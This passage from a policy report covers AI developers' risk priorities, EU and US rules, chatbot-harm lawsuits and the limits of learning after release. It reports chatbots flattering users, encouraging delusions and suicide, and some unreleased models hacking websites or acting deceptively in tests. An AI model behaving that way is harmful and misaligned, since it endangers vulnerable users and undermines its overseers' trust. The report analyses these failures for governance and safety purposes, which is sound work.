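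A developer could therefore discover a dangerous new use and have no published commitment to reconsider its list of risks. Developers could improve by adopting practices already in use. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

These scores measure what developers wrote in their frameworks, not what they did. Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected uses, and OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests, but neither would earn credit unless the company's framework included it. The standard was also deliberately high for a young industry, and the scoring involved judgement. SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve developers, write its framework, which came third. The low scores are still informative because it is easier for a company to drop a practice unnoticed if its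 framework doesn't mention it.

Some developers have made new commitments since then. In its governance framework, OpenAI lists monitoring after release, lessons from other deployed models and serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if it has reason to believe its original grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because people are using the model differently. This commits OpenAI to learning from use, but only for the most serious risks.

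### What a workable review would look like

A developer needs a regular process for revising its priorities, and can build much of it from existing practices. Under its governance framework, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models, and assesses the whole framework at least once a year. That may be often enough for weapons risks, but everyday uses can change faster. In the invented example, B would grow fourfold in six months and sixteenfold in a year. A developer with uses like this should update its counts every month and its ranking every three months. It could review the severity scale once a year, because frequent changes to the scale would make it hard to tell whether harm was rising.

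Some events should prompt a review without waiting for the next scheduled one:

- The forecast harm from a use, at the time when new safeguards could be ready, exceeds the harm from the lowest-ranked current priority.
- The developer releases a feature, such as memory or a voice, that could change what people do.
- Someone reports a death or another serious injury, even if it is the only known case.
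- Experienced testers think that something is wrong, even if they cannot say what.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that forecasts risk one month ahead because it expects to need up to a month to notice and correct a problem. If it waited to act until the risk reached the threshold, it could spend up to a month above it. They chose one month arbitrarily, and a developer that needs six months to retrain a model on sensitive conversations would have to forecast six months ahead.

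The developer also has to decide who makes the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A wider range of people, including the heads of security and compliance and the general counsel, can propose changes to the governance framework.

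Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute about who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the team's responsibilities among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. This brings expertise to each risk, but someone still has to compare the risks with one another and with uses that fall under none of them, such as personal advice.

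The person who decides which uses get safety work first should not also be responsible for increasing use of the product, since the uses that keep people coming back may be the ones that need restricting. Stelling and colleagues found that, of twelve developers, only Anthropic gave details of an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. In a workable arrangement, analysts would estimate how common each use is, outside experts such as doctors and social workers would estimate how severe the harm could be, and a named executive would set the order and record the reasons. The board would see cases in which the executive overruled the experts.

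Developers should also be able to remove uses from the priority list, because a list that only grows eventually stops setting priorities. A fall in a use's expected harm isn't enough reason to remove it, since the harm may have fallen only because the safeguards work. Suppose that B grows to 250,000 conversations a week, and that safety training cuts its rate of harmful replies from 2% to 0.2%. At a severity of 20, its expected harm falls from 100,000 units a week to 10,000. If the developer then stopped testing for the problem, a later model could return to the old rate without anyone noticing.

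A developer can safely reassign the staff dedicated to a use before it stops testing that use. It could move the team to other work once two consecutive reviews have found expected harm below half the level that made the use a priority. Setting a lower level for removal than for entry would keep small measurement errors from moving a use on and off the priority list. The developer would still run the automated tests on every new model and would bring the team back if a result was bad.

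The developer should also publish its reasons when it removes a priority. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell whether a change was sensible or just convenient. OpenAI has promised to publish any material change to its governance framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A similar record of changes in priorities for everyday uses would let outsiders check whether the harm had fallen or the developer had stopped looking for it.

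## Who outside the company can force a change of priorities?

Courts, regulators and legislators can force a developer to protect people in a use it had considered a low priority. First they have to decide how far a company is responsible for uses it never intended. The European Union has addressed this question in legislation, while American states and courts have mostly done so after someone was hurt.

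### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission's text defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider (the company that supplies it) intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that, according to *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't have to break a rule or aim at harm, so it would include asking a recipe program about a divorce.

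These terms matter most for high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The provider must assess the dangers of both the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse. After release, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. It must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to national authorities. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death.

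A chatbot has no fixed list of uses, so its provider has some freedom to choose the intended purpose. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their obligations. A developer could therefore reduce its duties by forbidding a use and leaving it out of the intended purpose, even if many customers ignored the ban.

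The duties may then pass to the customer. According to the legal magazine CEE Legal Matters, a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen job applications after Microsoft has forbidden this might unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system. Nobody takes over the duties when a person asks a chatbot for marriage advice, because the Act does not regulate private, non-professional users and personal advice is not on its high-risk list.

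### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU's high-risk rules before they took effect. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2028 for AI in regulated products. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the amendment also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. People were already using image generators to make both.

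| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not using manipulation, or exploiting vulnerable people, in ways that cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| Documenting general-purpose models, and assessing risks and reporting incidents for the most capable ones | In force since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | In force since 2 December 2026, after a delay |
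| Not supplying systems that generate the two kinds of banned images | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Monitoring high-risk systems after release and reporting incidents | Delayed until at least December 2027 |

The second row matters most for a product such as ChatGPT. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. The amendment expanded the office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

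A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to analyse four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also agrees to look for other systemic risks, monitor its models after release, give outside evaluators access, and report a death within ten days if it has reason to suspect a model was involved. The Code would therefore cover a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. It probably wouldn't cover thousands of people getting poor advice about their marriages, because no single case would be a serious incident.

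### Companion chatbot laws in New York and California

New York and California legislated after many people had become attached to chatbots. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that the companion is not human, and repeat this every three hours in a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

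California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for suicidal users and publish it. For users they know are minors, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that people can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator.

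New York's law defines a companion as a system *designed* to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship, while California's covers systems *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. The developer of a general assistant could tell a New York court that it never designed a companion, but that argument would be much weaker in California. California's wording seems better for unanticipated uses, since a developer can't escape it by describing its product narrowly.

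Neither law sets a standard for ordinary personal advice, and the annual count of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, or because a chatbot has started recommending a crisis line to anyone who sounds sad.

Other states may add more rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warned against moral panic. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers safeguards aimed at documented harms over age checks and outright bans. This approach would avoid many useless rules, but safeguards against a new use would come only after it had harmed someone.

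### The Federal Trade Commission's two inquiries

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. According to the FTC (2025), the questions covered how the companies made money from engagement, how they developed characters, and how they tested for harm before and after release. The inquiry was a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, but OpenAI still had to explain how it monitored a use it had not originally designed ChatGPT for.

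A second inquiry with a different focus began in the summer of 2026. On 14 October, the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

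Curi links the subpoenas to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The agency may still care about companion chatbots, but it made its most forceful demands about a newer and more dramatic problem. The subpoenas are a way to gather evidence and do not mean that either company broke the law.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots based on fictional characters or ones they create themselves. Garcia alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had sexualised conversations with her son and encouraged him to take his own life. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them.

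JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) describes Garcia's two main arguments, that the companies should be strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for harm to minors from the "foreseeable use of such products" and that Character.AI had designed the app negligently. Character.AI relied heavily on the First Amendment, arguing that the chatbots' output was protected speech. It could hardly have called companionship an unexpected use, because it was selling conversation with characters.

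In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the lawsuit against Character AI proceed, as Legal Newsline reported. She was "not prepared" to hold that Character AI's output was speech "at this stage", a qualification that Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* stresses. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so Conway made no finding about what caused Setzer's death. The parties settled in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case without a trial.

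### Raine v. OpenAI and the state lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that he came to confide in it, and that it drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that no one intervened.

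In October 2025, the Raines added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. They allege that OpenAI once had the model refuse to discuss suicide, but instructed it in May 2024, just before releasing GPT-4o, not to end such conversations. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take care instead. OpenAI could have had a good reason for the first change, because a flat refusal may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. Even so, whether that change was safe depends largely on how the model behaved when it continued these conversations.

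OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, and that he had broken the company's terms by using it without parental consent and getting around its safeguards. It attributed any harm at least partly to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

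"Unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own publications. The company described emotional reliance in the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, and by May 2025 it was testing how its models answered questions about suicide. But defence lawyers usually list every available argument, and a company can foresee that some users will mention suicide without foreseeing what will happen to a particular user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

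The Raines' complaint and OpenAI's answer set out each side's claims, not a court's findings. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California courts have since combined many of the private suits against the company into a coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already helped bring a dozen cases, filed four more on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding.

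Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They can therefore focus on what OpenAI told consumers and largely avoid the question of what it intended people to do with ChatGPT. Most of their examples involve physical harm or conduct that could lead to it, such as violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. They also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

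### What AI law could borrow from drug law

American drug law regulates unapproved uses of a drug whether or not the maker intended them. Doctors may prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but the maker generally may not promote it for that use. Under the regulator's rules, a company does not "intend" an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the drug that way. But it must report any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, even if the use was unapproved or the company does not think the drug was the cause. The report does not count as an admission that the drug caused harm.

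AI developers would benefit from a rule like the last one. The Raines cite OpenAI's own flags against it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal technology officials, asks what OpenAI's internal research and messages showed about sycophancy before the April 2025 update. Both raise fair questions, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to study a risk. If developers had to report serious harm and a report did not count as an admission, they would have less reason to avoid studying risks. A regulator could also combine reports from several developers and notice a pattern that no single company could see.

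Other parts of the system would be hard to transfer:

- A drug's label lists its approved uses and known side effects, so a company can tell which reactions are unexpected. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the system card, which is much less complete.
- A doctor decides whether an unapproved use is reasonable for a particular patient. A person who asks a chatbot for advice may have nobody in that role.
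- A tablet sold in March has the same ingredients as one sold in June. A report about a chatbot would have to record the version of the model, its instructions, and features such as memory.

The number of reports would also have to be manageable. JURIST cites OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. If each of those users required a report every week, a regulator would receive more than 60 million reports a year from one company. Requiring reports only of deaths and serious injuries would make more sense, although developers would often depend on families, doctors and the police to learn of them.

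### Does outside pressure improve the ranking of risks?

Companies have often announced changes soon after outsiders acted against them:

| Outside event | Company's change | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character Technologies, October 2024 | Character.AI announces pop-ups with suicide prevention resources | Same day |
| The Federal Trade Commission begins its companion study, 11 September 2025, and California's governor signs SB 243, 13 October | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s, 29 October | 48 days and 16 days |
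| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI announces plans for parental controls, 2 September | 7 days |
| Eight states sue OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces stronger age prediction, 30 October | 16 days |

OpenAI is unlikely to have conceived and planned parental controls in a week, so the Raines' lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the idea. The company had also studied emotional use in March 2025 and withdrawn its sycophantic update that April, before the Raines sued. By late 2026, plaintiffs and officials were acting against OpenAI so often that almost any announcement would have come soon after one of their actions.

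The evidence is stronger for Character.AI. Outside pressure is the most likely reason it banned open-ended chat for under-18s, since they were an important part of its audience and companies rarely turn away a large group of customers voluntarily. However, we can't tell from the dates how much of the effect came from the lawsuits and how much from the new law or the federal study.

A change made under pressure may not last. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and 40 attorneys general warned in a court filing that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the limits as voluntary and incomplete. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block a sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026)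 reports their claim that 2.1 million accounts belonged to American minors.

On 2 December, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder for its platform would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general may have secured this term, though the company did not say so. The bidder also committed to maintaining high safety standards, but the announcement does not mention the ban on open-ended chat. A judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

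Lawsuits alone don't explain the company's failure. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points to computing costs that rise with every conversation. Other developers might reasonably learn more from this case about the economics of companion apps than about the consequences of neglecting safety.

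Legal pressure can also distort priorities, because people sue over some harms much more readily than others. In the earlier invented example, how-to advice caused 100,000 units of harm a week in very small amounts, and advice about stopping medicines caused 40,000. Suppose that people recover damages for one in every 1,000 units of harm from the medical advice, but for none from the how-to advice, because each loss is too small to sue over. The developer would then pay for 40 units of harm a week from the smaller problem and none from the larger one. The developer might still be right to start with the medical advice, which was growing quickly, but the legal bill would not be a good reason to do so.

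OpenAI's priorities in October 2025 partly fit this pattern. Psychosis and suicidal thinking can lead to deaths that families, journalists and juries understand at once, and OpenAI published measurements of both but not of ordinary bad advice. But it also prioritized emotional reliance, which rarely produces a single event that someone could sue over. OpenAI's own research and the public reaction to sycophancy may explain that choice better than pressure from the courts does.

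The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom JURIST quotes, objects to strict liability, which makes developers pay for all harm regardless of fault. He argues that it compensates people for visible harm while courts overlook benefits that are harder to see. No one sues when a chatbot persuades a thousand people to see a doctor. If the developer has to pay for every failure but earns little from those successes, it may refuse to let the chatbot discuss health at all. The objection is serious, but it has less force against a negligence claim, in which the plaintiff has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

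Outside pressure has worked best on risks that a company already knew about and had left for later. To find new risks, or to rank those that rarely lead to lawsuits, regulators would do better to require developers to measure and report harm than to decide in advance which harms take priority. The EU's rules on post-market monitoring come close to this, but they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they will not cover personal advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

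## When does learning from use after release fail?

Iterative deployment and rules on post-market monitoring are both based on the assumption that a developer can release a system, watch what happens and correct any harm in time. This assumption holds for many uses of AI but often fails for several, including personal advice.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives two reasons for releasing AI systems in steps. The first is that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a developer learns more from a "tight feedback loop" than from planning without real-world experience. The second is that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt. OpenAI wanted society and AI to "co-evolve" while the stakes were still fairly low. Two years later, it used the same word about personal advice.

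In 2025, OpenAI tied this policy to a view of how AI develops. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person) will arrive in one sudden leap, OpenAI argued, developers can learn little about it from today's models and should treat every model with great caution. But if progress is continuous, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", because the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

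There is good evidence that tests miss things. OpenAI learned from real use that people misused GPT-3 in ways it had not expected. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues that standard tests may cover only the abilities researchers already know about, and can't reproduce the settings in which people will use a model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

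The method worked well in a case described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. But few people were using the model, and OpenAI was watching it closely. A change to ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people, whose use nobody monitors in the same way.

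OpenAI has accepted that learning from use after release has limits. In 2023, it said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. In 2025, it said it might restrict some models to trusted users or controlled settings.

The case for learning from use has four premises:

- Harm shows itself while it is still small.
- The developer can see the harm.
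- The developer can reverse it.
- The developer has a reason to act.

### Does harm show itself while it is still small?

Learning from use after release fails for harms that don't first appear on a small scale. If a terrorist built a biological weapon with a model's help, the first attack might kill thousands, and the developer could use what it learned only to prevent later attacks.

Learning from use can also fail when harms are rare, because a release small enough to be safe is often too small to reveal them. Suppose that a new feature seriously harms one user in a million each week, and that the developer needs four weeks to notice and fix it. If 500 million people have the feature, it harms about 2,000 of them before the fix. If the developer first tries it on 100,000 people for four weeks, the expected number of cases is 0.4, and there is a 67% chance that nobody in the trial is harmed,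 in which case the developer would probably conclude that the feature was safe.

Other harms build up slowly and spread across many people. The largest study of this kind is *Who's in Charge?*, in which researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower a person in one of three ways:

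- **Distorted beliefs.** Claude might tell someone who suspects a conspiracy that the evidence confirms it.
- **Distorted value judgements.** Claude might declare that a user's partner is toxic, without asking what the user wants from the relationship.
- **Distorted actions.** Claude might write romantic messages, complete with instructions on when to send them, for a user who sends them unchanged.

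A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

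About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A developer that looked only at its overall average would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of personal advice.

These figures measure potential harm, because the researchers usually could not see what people did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs of a distorted action, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice.

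The rate of severe cases could also be too high. The model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that standard counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The difference between personal and technical conversations is more reliable than the exact rates because it is so large.

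The study does not show whether people are losing skills. The researchers did not count every lost skill as a harm, since someone with GPS may be no worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars. Losing the ability to make personal decisions would be more serious. In some conversations, people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether these people used to make such decisions themselves.

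### Can the developer see it?

Privacy rules, business contracts and open-weight releases all hide some use from developers. Developers can also miss harm in conversations they have access to if nobody looks for it.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that one of the first signs of trouble came in March 2025, when people emailed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to say they had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as nobody else ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations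 with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

OpenAI's safety tools could recognise many of the messages that encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions, but recognising a dangerous conversation is of little use if nobody acts on the results.

Developers can't rely on complaints to reveal harm, because users may not recognize that they have been harmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had adopted a distorted belief continued to believe it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

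Slow changes are especially hard to see because developers delete most conversations after a limited time. To study trends, Anthropic's researchers had to use more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise.

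The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months. The researchers could not tell whether the new models behaved differently, users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people had begun leaving ratings. A developer in this position can see that something has changed but does not know what to reverse.

### Can the developer reverse it?

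A developer that combines many changes in one model may have to give up the good ones to remove a bad one. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025, it returned to a version from late March, which employees called GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman had said that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

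Users may also resist the correction, as they did in the #Keep4o protests. Some people found the safer GPT-5 cold, and by October 2025 OpenAI was letting customers choose a friendlier personality. This may have been a reasonable compromise, since a chatbot can be friendly without endorsing delusions. But the longer a harmful product stays on the market, the more people may depend on the features that need to change.

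A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and that people have already used these models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. A limited release can also leak. Meta gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but someone posted it online a week later.

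Even if one developer withdraws a capability, others may soon offer it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had used more computing power to train a model than GPT-3 required.

Changing a model cannot undo some consequences of its use, such as a death or a marriage that someone ended on bad advice.

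### Does the developer have a reason to act?

The safer choice is sometimes also the more profitable one. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as part of its research on long-term safety, and found that customers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. OpenAI's most vocal users also hated the sycophantic update, so the company had a commercial reason to withdraw the model quickly. Developers sometimes accept losses for safety as well. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays".

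Safety and profit can conflict when people use AI for personal advice. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B tests were more likely to come back every day to the sycophantic update, known inside OpenAI as HH. These results outweighed the doubts of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could probably have had one by April 2025.

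OpenAI still faced pressure to grow after it made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition. He told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI replied that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits can reflect usefulness, but they also increase when someone becomes dependent. A developer that relies on them therefore needs another measure to distinguish usefulness from dependence, such as whether regular users are seeing less of their friends.

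The reporting is good evidence that growth influenced OpenAI's decisions in 2025, because several employees confirmed the main events independently of the company's public statements. It does not show that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to meet the October target. Some of the employees spoke anonymously, and people unhappy with a company may be more willing to talk to reporters.

OpenAI's earlier dealings with the companion app Replika make it less likely that the problem surprised the company. Replika used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees wanted to stop supplying Replika, while others thought adults should be free to do as they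 liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Giving up one customer was probably easier for OpenAI than restraining ChatGPT, its main product by 2025.

Krueger and Miles Brundage helped write OpenAI's 2022 review of GPT-3, which argued that real use had taught the company far more than research alone could. Brundage later criticised how OpenAI used this argument. Fortune (2025) reported his objection that the company's newer account of its safety policy favours release unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Slow harms rarely produce such evidence, so they would almost never stop a release under that standard.

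Developers cannot count on their usual training methods to correct the problem either. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then chose among the answers using a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that developers have to train specifically against this kind of harm.

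### Has the public become a test population?

The Digital Humanism Initiative said AI companies are conducting "a huge ongoing field experiment" on the public without consent. Linnet Taylor, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, contrasts this with medicine, which adopted rules for research on people after the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. A university would need an ethics committee's approval to test whether flattery makes lonely people more dependent, but a company can release a flattering chatbot and study the results without such approval.

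Asking everyone affected for informed consent is not a workable remedy, as van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. A new technology may affect people whom nobody can identify in advance. If all of them had to consent, any one person could block something that would benefit millions. People also cannot give informed consent to risks that nobody yet knows about.

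Chatbots illustrate the first problem because users can ask about people who have not accepted any terms of service. For example, a woman might ask whether her husband is a narcissist. When Claude gave users a distorted picture of reality, the distortion was most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

Van de Poel therefore proposes 16 conditions for introducing a new technology responsibly. He derives them mainly from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and treat them justly. Eight of the conditions are enough to show where the release of the April 2025 update fell short.

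| Condition | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first | Partly met: OpenAI ran many tests, but did not require one for sycophancy |
| Monitor the risks | Partly met: OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days, but was not searching conversations for distress |
| Be able and willing to stop | Met for the update itself, although the restored version had a similar fault |
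| Scale up deliberately | Partly met: OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, but for too short a time to reveal slow harms |
| Inform the people involved | Hardly met: Altman announced improvements on the day, with no warning of possible faults |
| Obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body | Not met |
| Let people withdraw | Met for users, but not for people affected by the advice that others received |
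| Protect vulnerable people | Hardly met: OpenAI had tests for questions about suicide, but ChatGPT did not yet have parental controls |

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, so a release that fails one of them may still be acceptable. Few people would want a legislature to approve every update to a chatbot. But OpenAI could have met several of the other conditions with little effort, for example by telling people what it had changed.

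Mollen notes that some philosophers reject the comparison with experiments, arguing that calling every new technology an experiment makes the word too broad to explain anything. This objection is reasonable for the launch of ChatGPT, but not for an A/B test, in which the company gives different versions to different people and compares the results. Mollen also points out that companies keep private much of what they learn from real use, so the public bears the risk without gaining that knowledge.

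A more practical reply is that withholding a system also does harm. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to discuss virology. It might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students, and scientists trying to fight disease. Likewise, a chatbot that refused to give personal advice would fail people who have nobody else to ask.

The reply is strongest for uses with clear benefits. The evidence that personal advice helps people is weaker, since two randomised trials cited in *Who's in Charge?* found no discernible long-term improvement in wellbeing from sustained use of AI. The advice may still have been useful, because a good answer about a lease can save someone money without making them happier. But a developer cannot assume that the benefits of personal advice outweigh harms it has not measured.

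Learning from use after release also works only if the developer can stop when things go wrong. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, points out that an experiment implies that someone can cancel or adjust it. By that standard, releasing an open-weight model is not an experiment, because nobody can end the release.

### What could repair the method?

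No single alternative makes all four premises true.

| Alternative | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
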